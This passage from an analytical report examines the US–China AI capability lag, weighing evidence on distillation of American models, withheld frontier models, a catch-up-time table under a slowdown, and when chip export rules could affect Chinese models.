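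The number of exchanges each company allegedly collected does not match its rank among the followers. Alibaba allegedly collected more than eight times as many as Moonshot, but Moonshot made the best open-weight model of late 2026. Z.ai is not in the table, yet its models were among the best from any follower, and safeguards against distillation reportedly delayed its GLM-5.5. Z.ai may have learned from other companies' models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing. The allegations therefore suggest that some followers probably wanted Claude's answers a great deal, but they are not evidence of how much those answers improved the followers' models.

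SCSP itself cautions that converging scores do not prove that distillation was the cause, and it recognises real advances in Chinese engineering. The largest narrowing of the gap on Epoch AI's index ended in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure. Followers may have distilled American models before then, but the campaigns in the table do not explain that narrowing well.

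Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that Chinese researchers often use American models to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train an Alibaba model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

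Most of the projects that Reuters described involved smaller models or particular skills, so they are weak evidence of how the companies trained their best models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers with little compute because they can get the answer to a difficult problem once and reuse it many times. But the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

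A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions. SCSP reports a denial from the company, but it concerns a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

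Moonshot's own account of Kimi K3 supports the view that distillation is no longer the main source of progress. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) compares K3 with a technical talk that Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, gave in March 2026, four months before K3's release. It attributes the model's success to months of work on architecture and training techniques. But a company has little reason to credit a competitor's model in a talk, and a model can benefit from both better methods and distillation.

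Followers have useful methods of their own, and rivals in some leaders' home countries already use them. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. An American follower could therefore lose useful models to learn from if Chinese companies stopped publishing them.

### What followers can learn from withheld models

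When a leader trains a model but doesn't release it, followers can't train on its outputs. They may still learn that a capability is possible, and perhaps get some idea of the method from publications or former employees. Withheld models can therefore help researchers estimate how much followers gain from a leader's outputs and how much they gain from its discoveries.

Unreleased models also make the public lag look too short. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at less than two months. Another put it at about six months because Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February 2026.

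When Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the model scored higher on Raschka's scale than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about four and a half months earlier. But Anthropic may have finished training Mythos in mid-February, about eight months before Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale. If Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5, Moonshot took about eight months to match that capability and could learn from Fable 5's answers only during the last four and a half.

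One case cannot show whether Moonshot would have taken longer without those answers. With enough cases, researchers could measure how long followers took to match each leading model after its training ended, and check whether they took longer when the leader had withheld the model for longer. Each extra month of withholding should add about a month if followers depend entirely on the leader's answers, and nothing if they don't depend on them at all. The main obstacle is that companies rarely reveal when they finished training.

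Followers that lose access to a leading model can keep using model answers they have already collected, and can learn from open-weight models or older closed ones. In a February 2026 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers used GPT-4o, then almost two years old, to train a small model to plan the work of programming agents. Withholding a new model would affect followers' work on its new capabilities more than their work on skills that older models already demonstrate.

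Anthropic may have created a test of what happens when followers lose access to leading models. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause withholds models whose outputs followers could have used for training, but the delay also slows Anthropic.

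Neither is likely to give a clear result soon. Six weeks is less than the usual difference between followers' lags. OpenAI and Google can also keep releasing models, and followers may learn from those instead. If Anthropic continued to withhold its best models for a long time, followers would appear to catch up with its public models while the gap between them and the withheld models stayed the same or grew. Outsiders could measure that gap only if Anthropic published test results for the withheld models.

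### How long the lag would last if leaders slowed down

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the present lag doesn't show how long followers would take to catch up with a leader that slowed down. They want American companies to slow AI development to leave more time for work on safety and security, and ask whether China could catch up in the meantime.

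China's AI capabilities come partly from its own compute, talent and data, and partly from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. If the leaders slowed down, a follower would slow down too unless it depended mainly on its own resources.

The earlier formula shows how much this matters. The table applies it to the same follower, four months behind with a tenth of the leader's compute, and removes the follower's advantages one after another. In this example, the leader stops improving.

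| What the follower still has | Months to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the fourfold saving from distillation | 4 |
| No saving from distillation | 10 |
| Also, its methods improve only 1.5-fold a year | 14 |
| Also, its compute stops growing | 68 |

The same four-month lag could therefore take from four months to more than five years to close. The shortest time is unlikely because a follower learns less from a teacher as it approaches the teacher's level. The longest is also extreme because it assumes the follower's chip supply never grows and its researchers find improvements at only a modest rate. If the leader halved its pace instead of stopping, a follower that kept all its advantages would need eight months instead of four.

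tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and seems relatively easy to reduce. On this view, leaders that protected their models well could slow down with less risk of losing their lead. But if Moonshot's gains come mainly from its own architecture and training work, stopping distillation would buy much less time.

A large advantage in compute might allow the leader to slow down even if followers did catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. More compute can run more AI researchers and experiments, so the United States could speed up again later. Dan Wang, in the November 2026 Freedom Frequency essay *America and China*, puts the ratio at about seven and the American lead at six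 to nine months.

Wang's figures fit the formula even if distillation saves followers little compute. With no special savings, a sevenfold gap in compute would produce a lag of about nine months. A lag of six months would imply a 1.8-fold saving, and a lag of three to four months, as in Epoch AI's and Raschka's general estimates, would imply about a threefold saving. The shorter the assumed lag, the more dependent on the leaders the followers appear to be. National compute totals are only a rough guide to this dependence because individual companies train the models.

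Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If China did so and the largest American developer had a quarter of its country's compute, a ninefold national advantage would leave that developer with only 2.3 times as much compute as the Chinese project. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed or China moved ahead during a slowdown. In either case, the United States could not count on using its compute to recover the lead.

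### When the restrictions could show an effect

The chip rule cannot have a clear effect on models before mid-2027. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to the affected companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Models released soon after that will have been trained mostly under the old conditions. If the lag then grows by about 0.6 months per month, the increase will take nearly four months to exceed the usual variation of about two months, so the earliest convincing result would come in about June 2027. The government is taking comments on the rule until 19 January and could still change it.

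Data-centre contracts may change sooner. The Business Times reported that by late November Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. This suggests that the rule was already reducing Chinese companies' access to chips. However, the price could have fallen for other reasons, and neither change shows that the rule had harmed the companies' models.

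A longer lag would be convincing evidence that losing chips slows followers only if it appeared on the same private tests over several releases and grew most for the companies that had lost the most compute. It would help to compare Chinese followers with Amazon and Mistral, which face similar limits on distilling closed models but are not subject to the chip rule. If only the Chinese companies fell further behind, chips would be the more likely cause. If all of them did, the more likely cause would be the limits on distillation or faster progress by the leaders.

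Access to chips and leading models tightened at about the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also reports, so comparing one company's lag before and after November would measure both effects together. The leaders may also be speeding up, as METR found at Anthropic, in which case a follower would fall further behind even if it had kept full access to chips and leading models.

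Growing demand from users could also delay a company's new models, even without new restrictions, if the company moved chips from research to serving users. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported surging demand and a shortage of compute at Moonshot in July, four months before the rule. Huxiu reports that daily token use in China reached about 500 trillion in June 2026, nearly four times as much as six months earlier, and that research and service were competing for the same chips.

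If followers' lag behind the leaders stayed short, this would support the claim that catching up takes little compute only if the followers had lost a large part of theirs. They might instead have stockpiled chips, received licences, found domestic replacements or kept unauthorised access. Researchers would therefore need each company's model scores and an estimate of how much compute it still had.
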